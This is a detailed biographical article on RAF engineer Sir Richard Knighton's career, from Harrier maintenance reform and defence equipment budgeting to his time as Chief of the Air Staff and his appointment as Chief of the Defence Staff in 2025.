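# Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton: career from RAF engineer to Chief of the Defence Staff

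## Engineering officer and station commander, 1988 to 2011

Sir Richard Knighton, usually called Rich, is a Royal Air Force (RAF) engineer who became Chief of the Defence Staff on 2 September 2025. The Chief of the Defence Staff is the professional head of the British Armed Forces and the principal military adviser to the Defence Secretary and the government. Knighton had been Chief of the Air Staff, the professional head of the RAF, since June 2023, and was the first person in that post who had not been aircrew.

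The Ministry of Defence's biography, *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton KCB ADC FREng*, sets out the duties of the Chief of the Defence Staff and the Chief of the Air Staff. The Chief of the Defence Staff leads defence with the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. He sets strategy, subject to ministers' direction, commands current operations and leads relations with other countries' forces. He reports to the Defence Secretary and the Prime Minister. The Chief of the Air Staff has a narrower job. He plans and delivers the RAF's operations and looks after its people and its military capability, meaning its ability to carry out a task with the equipment, people, training, infrastructure and support it has.

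### Branches and ranks

Every RAF officer belongs to a branch. Aircrew branches include pilots and the officers who operate an aircraft's sensors and weapons. Ground branches do nearly everything else. The officer roles in Gradcracker's *University Air Squadron (UAS) Bursary Scheme* include engineering, logistics, intelligence, air traffic control, policing and music. An engineer officer is responsible for the people and processes that keep aircraft and equipment safe and available, while technicians in the non-commissioned ranks do most of the hands-on work. Knighton was the first head of the RAF since its foundation in 1918 who had not been a pilot, as Forces News' *Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton* noted in 2023.

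The ranks that matter for his career are these, with the army rank of the same level beside them.

| RAF rank | Army equivalent | Knighton reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Squadron leader | Major | 1998 |
| Wing commander | Lieutenant colonel | 2003 |
| Group captain | Colonel | 2007 |
| Air commodore | Brigadier | 2011 |
| Air vice-marshal | Major general | 2015 |
| Air marshal | Lieutenant general | 2018 |
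| Air chief marshal | General | 2023 |

A wing commander typically commands a flying squadron, and a group captain a station, which is the RAF's word for a base.

### School, Cambridge and a cadetship

Knighton grew up in Derbyshire and went to the comprehensive school at Hatton, in the south of the county. He won an RAF Sixth Form Scholarship while studying for his A levels, according to the University of Derby's *Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton's commendation video transcript*, from the ceremony at which he received an honorary doctorate. In his speech there, he said he could not quite remember deciding to be an engineer or to join the RAF, but put it somewhere in his mid-teens. His reasons were a sense of adventure and of service, the prospect of working with technology, and "maybe wearing a little bit of bling".

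Knighton told Eastern Eye in *Royal Air Force chief charts inclusive course for service* that he had committed himself to the RAF before university, and that a university scholarship followed his sixth-form scholarship. He had a job waiting while other final-year students were going round the graduate recruiters. He joined as a university cadet in 1988, the year he began engineering at Clare College, Cambridge, and graduated with first-class honours in 1991.

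The RAF used university cadetships to recruit officers before they had a degree, so cadets already belonged to the RAF as students. The defence minister Merlyn Rees told the Commons that the RAF had introduced the scheme in 1963 and that it sent suitable candidates to university before their air force training (Hansard, 1966). A contributor to a pilots' forum thread, *Flying training questions 1*, describes university cadets as acting pilot officers (the lowest officer rank) on a salary, though this is only a recollection. The RAF still offers something similar to medical students, who can receive a salary and have their tuition fees paid in their last two years of study.

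Under the scheme's rules, a cadet had to repay his tuition fees and the education element of his pay if he failed to graduate through lack of diligence or misconduct. The same applied if the RAF exceptionally let him leave before graduation or during his first five years of full-time service afterwards. Cadets who graduated went on to professional training and a career as commissioned officers. Knighton was also educated at the RAF College at Cranwell in Lincolnshire.

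### On the flight line

Knighton's first posts were on the Nimrod, a large jet that patrolled the sea and hunted submarines, and the Tornado F3, an air defence fighter. Little is recorded about these posts beyond the names of the aircraft. He told Eastern Eye that an RAF engineer officer is "never, at any point, the leading expert in a thing", because the technicians know the system better. The officer asks them, combines their answers and decides. Knighton said he had worked this way since his first job at 22 or 23.

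In 1998 the RAF promoted Knighton to squadron leader and made him senior engineering officer of 20 Squadron at RAF Wittering, near Stamford. The squadron was the operational conversion unit that taught pilots to fly the Harrier, a ground-attack jet that could take off and land vertically.

A senior engineering officer answers to the squadron's commander for the aircraft and the technicians who maintain them. Enough jets must be ready for the day's flying and all of them must be safe, and these demands sometimes conflict. The RAF's *Engineer Officer (Aerosystems)* lists present-day duties that include leading large teams of technicians, maintaining air-safety policy and overseeing the safety of munitions. On a fast-jet squadron, the daily work is receiving and dispatching aircraft, fixing faults and carrying out the smaller scheduled services.

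The Harrier's vertical-lift design made its structure prone to damage. When the damage went beyond the usual, the squadron had to wait an average of four days for specialist surveyors from RAF St Athan in Wales. If nobody had seen that kind of damage before, the manufacturer's engineers had to design a repair, which could add about two months. These figures come from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, whose report *Transforming logistics support for fast jets* (2007) describes the system before the reforms Knighton later worked on.

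Knighton held the post for two years. During that time he also served briefly in Italy as senior engineering officer of 1 Squadron, a front-line Harrier unit, to support NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. He did the same kind of job there, but the squadron was flying combat missions away from its home station.

In 2025, The Independent's *Starmer chooses RAF chief Sir Richard Knighton to lead armed forces* reported that the short stint in Italy was his only combat tour. It compared this with the Iraq and Afghanistan experience of General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army and the other reported candidate for Chief of the Defence Staff. The word "only" seems to come from the press. The RAF's account of his career lists the tour without calling it his only one, and Eastern Eye refers to "deployments to the Balkan conflicts" in the plural. But none of the published lists of his posts shows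 another operational tour, so the newspapers are probably right.

### From squadron to fleet

Knighton next joined the Tornado Integrated Project Team as fleet manager for all versions of the aircraft. An integrated project team was the ministry's unit for supporting, and often buying, one type of equipment. It held a budget and placed the contracts for spares and repair. Unlike a squadron engineer, who looks after the jets on one flight line, a fleet manager has to consider every aircraft of the type, including those dismantled for repair, and plan when each goes in for overhaul so that the squadrons do not run short.

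The Tornado fleet was awkward to manage because the F3 fighter and the GR4 bomber did different jobs, and Britain shared the programme with Germany and Italy. The National Audit Office's *AD Tornado Support Services, RAF Wyton* (2013), which describes the arrangements as they stood in about 2006, explains that a NATO agency placed the contracts for common airframe and engine support while each country arranged its own maintenance. Repair took place at four levels, from the squadron up to the manufacturer, and at bases from Scotland to Wales. Minor modifications often never reached the whole fleet, so Tornados flew at several different standards while unused modification kits sat in store. The project team's costs came to £601 million in 2001-02, which was during Knighton's time there, judging by the order of his posts.

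In 2003 he took the Advanced Command and Staff Course, a year-long course that prepares officers of all three services for senior staff work and command. The RAF promoted him to wing commander during the course, and according to the University of Derby he finished top of his class.

### Changing how industry supported the Harrier

He returned to the Harrier in 2004 at RAF Wyton in Cambridgeshire, where he spent about eighteen months leading the team responsible for changing how industry supported the aircraft. This is the best documented of his early jobs because the National Audit Office examined the results.

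The old contracts paid companies for spare parts and repairs, so a manufacturer earned more when aircraft broke down more often, and the ministry carried most of the risk. The ministry wanted to replace these contracts with availability contracts, under which it paid for an agreed number of aircraft or engines fit for use. The company then bore the cost of every spare part, which gave it a reason to make the aircraft more reliable. If the work cost less than the target price, the two sides shared the saving.

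Work in the hangar also changed. Mechanics had traditionally brought parts and tools to a stationary aircraft. On the new "pulse line" at RAF Cottesmore, the Harrier's other main base, managers split the overhaul into packages of equal length and moved the aircraft from one work area to the next, much as in a car factory. RAF technicians worked on the line alongside staff from the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The time for a minor overhaul fell from 115 working days to 93.

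That line opened in October 2002, before Knighton arrived. The main Harrier contract of his time dates from November 2004. It cost £59.6 million and combined scheduled maintenance with the upgrade from the GR7 to the GR9 standard, so mechanics stripped each aircraft down once instead of twice. The upgrade took 43 per cent less time than it had at BAE Systems' site at Warton. The ministry estimated that the traditional method would have kept 11 more Harriers away from the front line.

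In July 2005 ministers extended the Harriers' deployment to Afghanistan. The jets there would pass the flying hours at which they were due for overhaul, so Cottesmore had to overhaul five of them within seven months, for no more than £3.9 million, without delaying the upgrade. The base took on and trained 110 extra people, fitted a second line into the hangar, and met the deadline and the budget. FlightGlobal reported on another part of the same programme, an availability contract worth over £30 million for parts such as canopies and undercarriage doors, and put the expected savings from the Harrier logistics changes at more than £40 million by 2009.

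The Harrier project team's costs were £110 million in 2001-02 but only £70 million five years later, leaving aside capital spending on the upgrade. The National Audit Office judged the Harrier and Tornado reforms together to be good value for money so far, but it also found problems. The number of Harriers ready for the squadrons had been below target for years. It recovered in late 2006 against a revised target, after the ministry had changed its definition of availability to exclude all aircraft in deep maintenance. The RAF could not supply all the technicians it had promised for the lines, and spares often came late. Each project team was more than ten per cent short of staff just as it was replacing dozens of small contracts with a few very large ones. The auditors also found that the need to save money had driven the reform, and that the ministry did not clearly understand how cuts in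 support would affect the flying hours it got.

It is hard to say how much of this was Knighton's doing. The auditors credited "a few RAF personnel" with driving the change but did not name them. He inherited the pulse line and the plan for a combined upgrade, and he left before the GR9's target date of September 2006. The signing of the upgrade contract and most of the work for Afghanistan fell within his eighteen months.

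### Staff posts, 2006 to 2009

In 2006 Knighton became military assistant to the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Equipment Capability), the officer at the Ministry of Defence who planned what equipment the forces would need. A military assistant runs a senior officer's private office and sees most of the work that reaches that officer. Knighton later held a successor to the Deputy Chief's post. The RAF's list of his posts dates the assistant appointment to 2004, but he finished a staff course that year and then spent eighteen months on the Harrier, so he could not have started before about 2006.

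He became a group captain in mid-2007 and moved to Air Command, the RAF's headquarters at High Wycombe, as Deputy Assistant Chief of Staff for strategy and plans. That April, the ministry had made the RAF's front-line command accountable for the logistics support budget, which a separate logistics organisation had previously held. Planners at High Wycombe could now weigh the cost of repairs against the flying they wanted. In 2009 he attended the Royal College of Defence Studies in London, which teaches strategy to officers and officials likely to reach the top ranks.

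### RAF Wittering and the end of the Harrier

Later in 2009 he took command of RAF Wittering, where he had been a squadron engineer ten years before. The RAF's *Interview With The Station Commander* describes station command as a chance that comes only once. Wittering's commander also headed the RAF's Logistics Force. At a later handover, the RAF described the double role as keeping the station and its airfield running smoothly and supporting air operations with specialist logistics and engineering squadrons. Knighton was the first engineer officer to hold both posts.

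The station's flying still centred on Harrier training, and the aircraft seemed to have years left. While Knighton was working on its support contracts, FlightGlobal had reported that the ministry expected to retire the Harrier GR9 "in the late 2010s", and that some in the industry thought it could fly beyond 2020. BAE Systems had since won a £574 million contract to look after the Harriers for the rest of their service life, The Engineer reported.

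In March 2010, the RAF disbanded 20 Squadron, Knighton's old unit, at Wittering and gave its training role to 4 Squadron. On 19 October, the government published its Strategic Defence and Security Review, a plan for cutting defence spending, and announced that it would withdraw the Harrier altogether. The news was a total shock at both Harrier bases, according to *The Final Day of the Harrier*, by the aviation photography site Targeta. The retirement was first set for April 2011, but the ministry brought it forward to 15 December 2010.

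Targeta's *RAF Wittering* describes visits to the station in those last weeks. Morale was low, and the RAF and Royal Navy people there did not know where they would go next. Flying was down to about two sorties a day. On 9 December the last four Harriers to land at Wittering came back in formation, and the leader hovered and dipped its nose to the control tower. The same review cancelled the new version of the Nimrod, reduced the Tornado force and planned to cut the RAF to 33,000 people by 2015, so the uncertainty affected much more than the Harrier force. As station commander, Knighton was responsible for the people Targeta describes, but this photographer's report does not cover how he handled the situation.

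Wittering lost its resident jets but kept its place in RAF logistics. Its airfield did not reopen until 2014, according to the RAF, and the first new squadrons moved in in early 2015. Knighton had left by May 2011, when he became an air commodore and returned to the Ministry of Defence to work on the RAF's share of the equipment budget.

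## Planning and budgeting for military equipment, 2011 to 2023

In May 2011 Knighton became Director of Air Plans at the Ministry of Defence, a post that the ministry later renamed Head of Finance and Military Capability (Air). The forces wanted more equipment than the ministry could pay for, and he spent most of the next eleven years, in increasingly senior jobs, working on what to leave out.

### How the ministry decides what to buy

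According to the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2020 to 2030* (2021), the proposals come mainly from the four front-line commands: Navy, Army, Air, and Strategic Command, which looks after shared needs such as intelligence and medical services. Each command sets its detailed requirements and manages its own list of projects. Delivery organisations such as Defence Equipment & Support then deal with the manufacturers on the commands' behalf, much as Knighton's Tornado and Harrier project teams had done.

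Every year the ministry's head office gives each command a budget for the next year and provisional figures for the nine years after that. These budgets cover people and buildings as well as equipment, so a command that is short of money can take it from equipment.

Ministers make the final choices. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the Permanent Secretary, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, told MPs that the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Defence Secretary would decide together how to spend a large increase in funding, and that the Prime Minister would make the final decision. Lovegrove also thought the ministry had handed too much power to the commands. The auditors had found that head office could not easily see the commands' financial information or challenge their judgements.

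Knighton worked on both sides of this system. He weighed requests against money in head office, first in air plans and later as an assistant chief and then deputy chief of the defence staff. He belonged to the service making the requests when he was Assistant Chief of the Air Staff and later at Air Command.

### Air plans and the Future Combat Air System

Knighton joined air plans a few months after the 2010 defence review. Lovegrove told the committee that this review had made the budget affordable by removing nearly everything the ministry had not yet signed for, including some very important capabilities. The 2015 review restored many of them, including a maritime patrol aircraft to replace the cancelled Nimrod, but did not provide enough money. Knighton's advice from those years is not public.

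According to the RAF, Knighton "set up and led" the Future Combat Air System programme in 2014. The programme aims to replace the Typhoon, the RAF's main fighter. By 2022 the plan centred on a new aircraft called Tempest, and the Ministry of Defence was also studying uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside it.

The claim that he created the programme rests on the RAF's own account, and he can't have led it for much more than a year, because he moved to his next post in January 2015. Major funding also came later. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Knighton said the government put in about £2 billion in 2015 to rebuild skills and investigate the technology, and left the next funding decision until 2020. He may well have started the programme, but it did not yet have a funded aircraft in 2014. He had more influence over it later, as deputy chief.

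Knighton was Assistant Chief of the Air Staff from January 2015 to January 2017. He sat on the Air Force Board, the RAF's senior management body, and was a non-executive member of the board of the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates civilian flying.

He then returned to head office as Assistant Chief of the Defence Staff (Capability and Force Design), where his work covered all the services. During his two years there, the ministry ran the Modernising Defence Programme, a review of what the forces needed. Knighton later said it helped shape the ministry's thinking before the 2021 review. The National Audit Office called it a missed opportunity to settle priorities and make the equipment programme affordable.

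### Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff, 2018 to 2022

Knighton became an air marshal and Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Financial and Military Capability) in December 2018. The RAF's list gives 2019, perhaps because the London Gazette, the government's official journal, published the appointment on 8 January that year. The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2019) gives Knighton's full title, but Parliament listed his predecessor and successor in the same post under "Military Capability" alone.

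The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Air Marshal Richard Knighton CB FREng* describes the job as setting the overall defence programme and running the "balance of investment" process, which compares the value of spending on different capabilities. The results appeared in the Equipment Plan, a yearly forecast of the ministry's spending on buying and supporting equipment over ten years. The ministry introduced the plan in 2012, after a period of weak financial management, to show Parliament that it could afford its plans.

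| Plan | Forecast cost | Budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2028 | £193.3bn | £186.4bn | £7.0bn over |
| 2019–2029 | £183.6bn | £180.7bn | £2.9bn over |
| 2020–2030 | £197.4bn | £190.0bn | £7.3bn over |
| 2021–2031 | about £234bn | £238bn | £4.3bn under |
| 2022–2032 | about £240bn | about £242bn | £2.6bn under |

Knighton inherited the first of these plans, which the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2018 to 2028* judged unaffordable a month before he took over. The auditors also judged the next two unaffordable. The ministry kept changing how it calculated the shortfall, and the auditors warned against comparing different years, so the apparent improvement in the 2019 plan is not good evidence of progress. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2019 to 2029* (2020) gave an upper estimate of £13.0 billion for that year's shortfall.

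### The 2020 to 2030 plan

The 2020 plan shows how the ministry arrived at these totals. Project teams expected their equipment to cost £212.8 billion. The ministry subtracted £16.9 billion for savings and delays, and added £1.3 billion for fuel and foreign currency. After rounding, the forecast cost was £197.4 billion, compared with a budget of £190.0 billion, which was 41 per cent of all planned defence spending. The ministry thought the gap of £7.3 billion could be as small as £1.8 billion or as large as £17.4 billion.

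The shortage also fell entirely in the first five years, when costs exceeded the budget by £8.3 billion. In the second five, costs were slightly below budget. The ministry had routinely stayed within each year's budget by delaying projects, which raised their total cost and made later gaps bigger. It began 2020-21 with no contingency money for equipment.

The National Audit Office thought even the £7.3 billion was probably too low. One reason was that commands had cut £10.4 billion from their forecasts because they expected projects to run late, a deduction the ministry called "realism". But the ministry normally still has to pay for a late project, and it had removed this money from the plan instead of moving it to later years. Three of the organisations holding equipment budgets told head office that they had used these deductions to hold down costs.

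The ministry was also counting on £12.3 billion of efficiency savings but had firm plans for only two-thirds of them. Air Command had firm plans for 43 per cent of its share. The ministry's own cost analysts thought the projects would cost £3.9 billion more than the project teams had forecast.

Finally, the plan did not cover the full cost of the future combat aircraft, a new Typhoon radar or more F-35s, the jets that fly from the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers. The auditors roughly estimated that filling such gaps would cost at least £20 billion, not including Air Command's gaps.

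### What Knighton told MPs

In November 2020, after the ministry had drawn up these figures, the government announced an extra £16.5 billion for defence over four years. In February 2021, Knighton told the Public Accounts Committee that there was "a level of underfunding that will need to be addressed" and that some of the new money would have to go on it. He also called the increase "enormously welcome" and said he had seen nothing like it in 30 years in the RAF.

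His first priority was what he called "the boring stuff", meaning spare parts and support. The ministry had spent billions on new equipment, he said, and now had to make sure the forces could use it. He had done similar work on the Harrier.

Knighton distinguished between projects the ministry had funded and those politicians had promised. The plan had money for eight Type 26 frigates, although the ministry had ordered only three. Asked about the Type 32, a ship the Prime Minister had just announced, he said he could not explain what it was and that it was not yet in the plan. The Prime Minister had spoken of laser-armed warships and of artificial intelligence choosing the response to an ambush. Knighton said some of the technology was already in the programme, but he treated the speech as a description of the future and could not say what that future would cost. He would not say how many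 more F-35s Britain would buy, because ministers had not decided.

Knighton said less about the auditors' main complaint, that the ministry's forecasts were unreliable. Charlie Pate, the ministry's finance director, answered most questions on this and argued that the commands needed demanding savings targets. That may be true, but it does not justify counting the savings before there is a plan to achieve them.

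Knighton told the committee that work on Ajax, the army's new armoured vehicle, was "progressing extremely well" and that there was no question of cancelling it. But by the end of the year, the ministry had published a health and safety report on the programme, after trials in which the vehicle may have damaged soldiers' hearing. The report identified serious failings in how information reached senior decision-makers, so Knighton may not have known how serious the problems were.

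### The 2021 defence review

The government published its Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy in 2021. Much of the analysis behind the equipment choices came from Knighton's post. He told the Public Accounts Committee in February 2022 that officials had studied the conflicts Britain was likely to face to find the greatest risks. They then tried to close known gaps and leave some money free for new technology. His job was to prepare options that balanced "the capability risk and the financial risk" for ministers to choose from.

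The resulting plan was £48 billion bigger than the last one. It funded the new Typhoon radar and the next phase of the Future Combat Air System. It also allowed for 26 more F-35s in addition to the 48 already on order, for a total of 74; Britain had once intended to buy 138. Planners left £4.1 billion unassigned for the second half of the decade so that the forces could buy technology that had not yet matured. The 2020 plan had contained no such reserve.

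To help pay for this, ministers agreed to retire about 30 of the oldest Typhoons by 2025. Knighton had to defend that decision four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mark Francois, a Conservative MP and former defence minister, wanted to keep the jets, in storage if necessary, in case Britain had to fight at short notice. Knighton replied that they were much less capable than the newer Typhoons and would be very expensive to keep flying. He said storing them would not solve the problem, because the RAF would also have to keep the spares and the skills to maintain them. This engineer's argument was strong on cost but did not really address Francois's worry about numbers, since the new combat aircraft was many years away.

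The new aircraft was itself a financial risk. The ministry had estimated that Britain would pay between £10 billion and £17 billion over ten years if it covered 60 per cent of the total, but Knighton said the plan contained £8.65 billion. He expected the ministry to have spent about £1.2 billion by the end of 2024, when it would know more about the price and what partners such as Italy and Japan would pay. He accepted that the decision made then might end the British-led programme.

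The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2021 to 2031* recognised improvements but warned that the ministry was still too optimistic about budgets, costs and savings. The plan relied on about £4 billion of cost reductions that nobody had yet identified. It also assumed that the defence budget would keep growing after 2025, which the Treasury had accepted for planning purposes but had not promised. The ministry did much of the work on the next plan before Knighton left, and that plan was still under budget. The National Audit Office's *Equipment Plan 2023 to 2033* found that the following plan was £16.9 billion over budget. As Chief of the Defence Staff, Knighton would face similar questions about the delayed Defence Investment Plan.

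### Honours and the return to Air Command

Knighton became a Companion of the Order of the Bath in the 2017 New Year Honours. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow in 2020 for his work in military aviation engineering, equipment procurement and programme management. The London Gazette announced his knighthood, as a Knight Commander of the Order of the Bath, in the Birthday Honours of 2 June 2022, although some accounts date it to 2023.

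By then he had left head office. In May 2022 he became Deputy Commander Capability at Air Command, responsible for people as well as equipment. His job was to carry out the RAF's strategy through training, digital systems, buildings and support, and to help plan what the RAF called the Next Generation Air Force. He now had to set priorities within the kind of budget he had previously helped to allocate. His responsibility for personnel also brought him closer to the RAF's recruitment discrimination case, which he later had to deal with as Chief of the Air Staff. He stayed at Air Command for a year.

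## Chief of the Air Staff, 2023 to 2025

Sky News reported that Knighton would be the next Chief of the Air Staff before the Ministry of Defence had announced it. A former RAF officer told the broadcaster it was "extraordinary" that someone could rise to command the RAF without deploying to Iraq or Afghanistan, while another source welcomed the end of "an important glass ceiling". Niles repeated both comments in *Non-Pilot May Head RAF For First Time*, on the aviation site AVweb, and added that Knighton had "never been on the front lines". This was overstated, since Knighton had supported Harrier missions over Kosovo from Italy in 1999.

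The ministry announced the appointment on 31 March 2023, as Osborne reported in *RAF Breaks Tradition With Non-Pilot Air Chief*. The RAF's *Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton appointed new Chief of the Air Staff* gives the official reasons. Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, said Knighton's earlier jobs had equipped him to lead "a modern, innovative and diverse Service". Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then Chief of the Defence Staff, thought an engineer was the right person to adopt the new technology the RAF could expect.

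Neither man answered the former officer's complaint, which was about war service rather than flying. They could have said that the head of the RAF does not command operations, and that much of the job concerns money, equipment and people, which Knighton knew well. But the head also has to judge how the service would fight, and an officer who had commanded combat operations would have had more experience to draw on.

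Knighton took over from Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston on 2 June 2023, in a ceremony at Cranwell. Forces News' *Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton officially takes over command* put the size of the service at 37,000 regulars and reservists and 4,000 civil servants. Their satisfaction with service life was the lowest since surveys began in 2007. He also inherited two conduct cases from Wigston's time.

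### The recruitment inquiry

In 2020 and 2021, RAF recruiters moved 161 women and people from ethnic minorities into initial training ahead of other candidates. Wigston had set diversity targets, and the RAF wanted 40 per cent of the force to be female and 20 per cent to come from ethnic minorities by 2030. British law allows employers to take "positive action", such as encouraging under-represented groups to apply, but generally forbids them to favour people because of their sex or race. The RAF believed that it was acting lawfully.

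Group Captain Lizzy Nicholl, who became head of recruiting after these intakes, told her superiors that fast-tracking was unlawful. She resigned in August 2022, according to European Security & Defence, and Wigston ordered an inquiry the next month. The inquiry was non-statutory, so the investigators had no legal power to make witnesses give evidence.

Knighton published the investigators' report on 29 June 2023, less than four weeks after taking command. They found that the drive to meet the targets had led to unlawful discrimination. According to the BBC's *RAF diversity targets discriminated against white men*, they described the pressure on Nicholl as "significant, and at times unreasonable", but not bullying, and called her decision to resign reasonable.

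In his *Chief of the Air Staff Statement on RAF Recruiting Inquiry*, Knighton accepted all 12 recommendations and apologised to the men affected, to Nicholl and to her team. The RAF offered to pay 31 men a £5,000 joining bonus that they had probably missed. He said entry standards had not fallen, because everyone whose training the RAF brought forward had already passed selection. He admitted that senior leaders' long-term goals had wrongly become personal performance targets.

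Knighton's apology was thorough, but it did not explain why the recruiting staff's superiors had ignored their warnings. He said that the staff had acted "with the best of intentions" and that some of them had raised concerns at the time. The BBC noted that the inquiry had not named or blamed anyone, and that Nicholl was still expected to take the RAF to an employment tribunal. The RAF conceded that its 2030 target was unrealistic.

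Knighton was at the Ministry of Defence's head office when recruiters made these decisions, but he had moved to Air Command, with responsibility for personnel, about three months before Nicholl resigned. According to Personnel Today, Nicholl's chain of command ran through Air Vice-Marshal Maria Byford to Wigston.

### The Red Arrows

The second case concerned the Red Arrows, the RAF's aerobatic display team. Three women had gone directly to Wigston with serious allegations about the team, and he commissioned an inquiry in December 2021. The investigators considered evidence going back to 2017 and finished in the summer of 2022. The RAF then opened a second investigation into how officers had led and managed the squadron.

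Knighton published both reports on 1 November 2023, five months into the job. In his *Statement from the Chief of the Air Staff*, he said unacceptable behaviour had been "widespread and 'normalised'". It included sexual harassment, bullying and heavy drinking, and bystanders had not challenged it. He wrote that he was appalled, apologised unreservedly and accepted all the recommendations. The Centre for Military Justice's *Red Arrows* (2023) highlighted harsher details, including that men had treated servicewomen as "property" and that women had suffered for helping the inquiry. The charity also complained that the RAF had redacted the reports extremely heavily. Knighton said the RAF had promised witnesses confidentiality and had to protect personal data.

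Six days later he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the RAF had dismissed two people. In an earlier statement, *Royal Air Force Aerobatics team*, the RAF had said that its police investigated specific allegations but found no criminal cases to answer. Sarah Atherton, a Conservative MP, asked why the RAF had not passed the cases to the civilian police. Knighton replied that the military justice system brought more cases of this kind to trial and won more convictions. That may be true in general, but this case had produced no trials.

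Martin Docherty-Hughes, a Scottish National Party MP, said that a statutory inquiry would have forced the RAF to change. Knighton had not been involved in the decision not to hold one, but defended it. He said that a statutory inquiry could have compelled witnesses to appear but might have taken years, and that people were more likely to speak openly in confidence. He told the committee that a minority behaved in this way and that women he had worked with did not recognise the RAF as misogynistic. Atherton said that some witnesses had contacted her to dispute his account of how well the RAF was keeping them informed.

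Knighton had confidence in the team's current leaders and said that few people from the period under investigation still served on the squadron. But later that month, Forces News reported, the defence minister Andrew Murrison told the same committee that the Red Arrows were "best described as being in special measures", without explaining what this involved.

### Operations in the Middle East and Europe

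When Knighton appeared before the Defence Committee, MPs also asked him about the war in Gaza, which had begun a month earlier. He said the RAF had eight Typhoon fighters and a Voyager refuelling aircraft in Cyprus as part of the long campaign against Islamic State. An A400M transport had been flying aid into the region and people out of it. A P-8 patrol aircraft had moved at very short notice from RAF Lossiemouth, in Scotland, to Sigonella in Sicily.

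From January 2024, RAF Typhoons joined American forces in air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen and was attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. In Europe, the RAF took part in NATO air policing, in which allies keep fighters ready to intercept aircraft that approach or enter the alliance's airspace. It also flew aid to Gaza and supplied Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence's biography of Knighton calls this the RAF's most intense period of operational demand for more than a decade, but gives no figures for comparison.

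As head of the RAF, Knighton had to provide enough aircraft, crews and weapons for these missions, but he did not decide whether they went ahead. Ministers authorised the strikes on Yemen, and Radakin commanded British operations. When the committee's chair asked Knighton what other steps he had taken over the Middle East, he described the forces already there and praised the team at Lossiemouth.

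### Readiness and air defence

Knighton thought the RAF had spent too long preparing for the wrong kind of war. In the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan, British aircraft had flown almost unopposed, at least above ten thousand feet. Against Russia they would have to fight for control of the air. He set this out most fully in a lecture the RAF published as *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2024), which he gave on 11 November at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He wanted Britain to be strong enough to deter a major war, but did not ask for a force that could win an all-out one.

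His immediate priorities were people, buildings and what he called "enablers", meaning weapon stocks, spares, ground equipment and extra crews. The RAF could not fully use its aircraft because it lacked these enablers, so modest spending on them would produce more flying. He had made a similar argument to MPs in 2021 about spending on "the boring stuff". He reported that voluntary departures had returned to normal levels and that monthly applications had almost doubled in two years. But new recruits take years to train, and he expected the shortage of people to dominate his time as chief.

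He also wanted new equipment to reach the squadrons faster. On a recent visit to Ukraine, people had told him that one side could counter the other's new weapon or tactic in as little as three weeks. British testing and approval took far longer. The RAF would have to "do less testing and live with lower standards of assured performance and quality", he said. He had made a similar case a year earlier, according to King's College London's *RAF needs to adapt as world becomes more unstable* (2023), when he suggested keeping on the shelf equipment that engineers knew would work, even if they had not proved its reliability to one failure in a million or in a hundred million. He argued that air safety rules already let the responsible commanders balance these risks, but he did not say which tests he would drop.

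Air and missile defence was a harder problem because Britain had neglected it for three decades. Knighton had seen Israel's Iron Dome intercept rockets over Tel Aviv in 2021 and thought it "unbelievably impressive", but he ruled out a British copy. Israel is about the size of Wales, while Britain's important sites are far apart and would cost too much to cover in full.

Knighton proposed to start by connecting the systems that Britain and its NATO allies already had. The next step was better warning. Britain's ground radars were ageing and fixed in place, so he favoured a network of mobile ones. He also counted attack as part of defence, because Ukraine could not shield itself from thousands of Russian glide bombs and needed to hit the aircraft that dropped them. His lecture gave ministers a sensible order of work but no costs or dates, and he did not say which places Britain would protect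 first.

All of this depended on sharing information quickly. In his *DSEI Keynote 2023*, given at an arms fair about a hundred days after he took command, Knighton described Nexus, a network the RAF was developing to pass data between aircraft, sensors and headquarters. It had over 300 users. The navy and army were building their own versions, and he wanted a single government-owned system. He accused large defence companies of charging the forces to adapt systems they controlled, and newer companies of trying to make customers dependent on theirs.

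By 17 July, when he gave his *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference* (2025), he was more concerned with who would be in command. NATO organises its forces into separate land, sea and air components, which made it hard to direct an operation that used all three along with space and cyber forces. "I don't know the answer to this NATO conundrum", he said. He proposed a shared training area in Europe, perhaps in Sweden or Finland, where allies could try out solutions, since aviation agencies and airlines had considered it too difficult to close airspace over the North Sea.

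### Uncrewed aircraft

The RAF could not expect many more crewed fighters soon. In his 2024 lecture, Knighton counted seven Typhoon squadrons and two F-35 squadrons, with a third F-35 squadron to come. Britain was developing the next fighter with Italy and Japan through the Global Combat Air Programme, and it was due in 2035. Knighton told the Defence Committee in February 2024 that the ministry's head office still held the programme's budget and would pass it to the RAF over the next year or two. Until the new fighter arrived, he looked to uncrewed aircraft to increase the RAF's numbers.

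The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in March 2024, explains how autonomous collaborative platforms would work beside crewed jets. These are uncrewed vehicles that can carry out some tasks by themselves and operate with other aircraft. A group might fly ahead of the fighters to find targets, jam radars, act as decoys or relay messages, and some would carry weapons. Each would cost about a tenth as much as a crewed aircraft, so a commander could send them where the risk to a pilot would be too high.

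The RAF divided its uncrewed aircraft into three tiers according to how much a loss would matter. Disposable aircraft would fly one mission or very few, and the RAF planned to have some in use by the end of 2024. "Attritable" aircraft would normally return, but commanders could accept losing them. The RAF planned to make these a critical part of its combat force by 2030. Losing a top-tier aircraft would significantly affect how the RAF fought. By 2035, uncrewed aircraft were to work smoothly with the new fighter.

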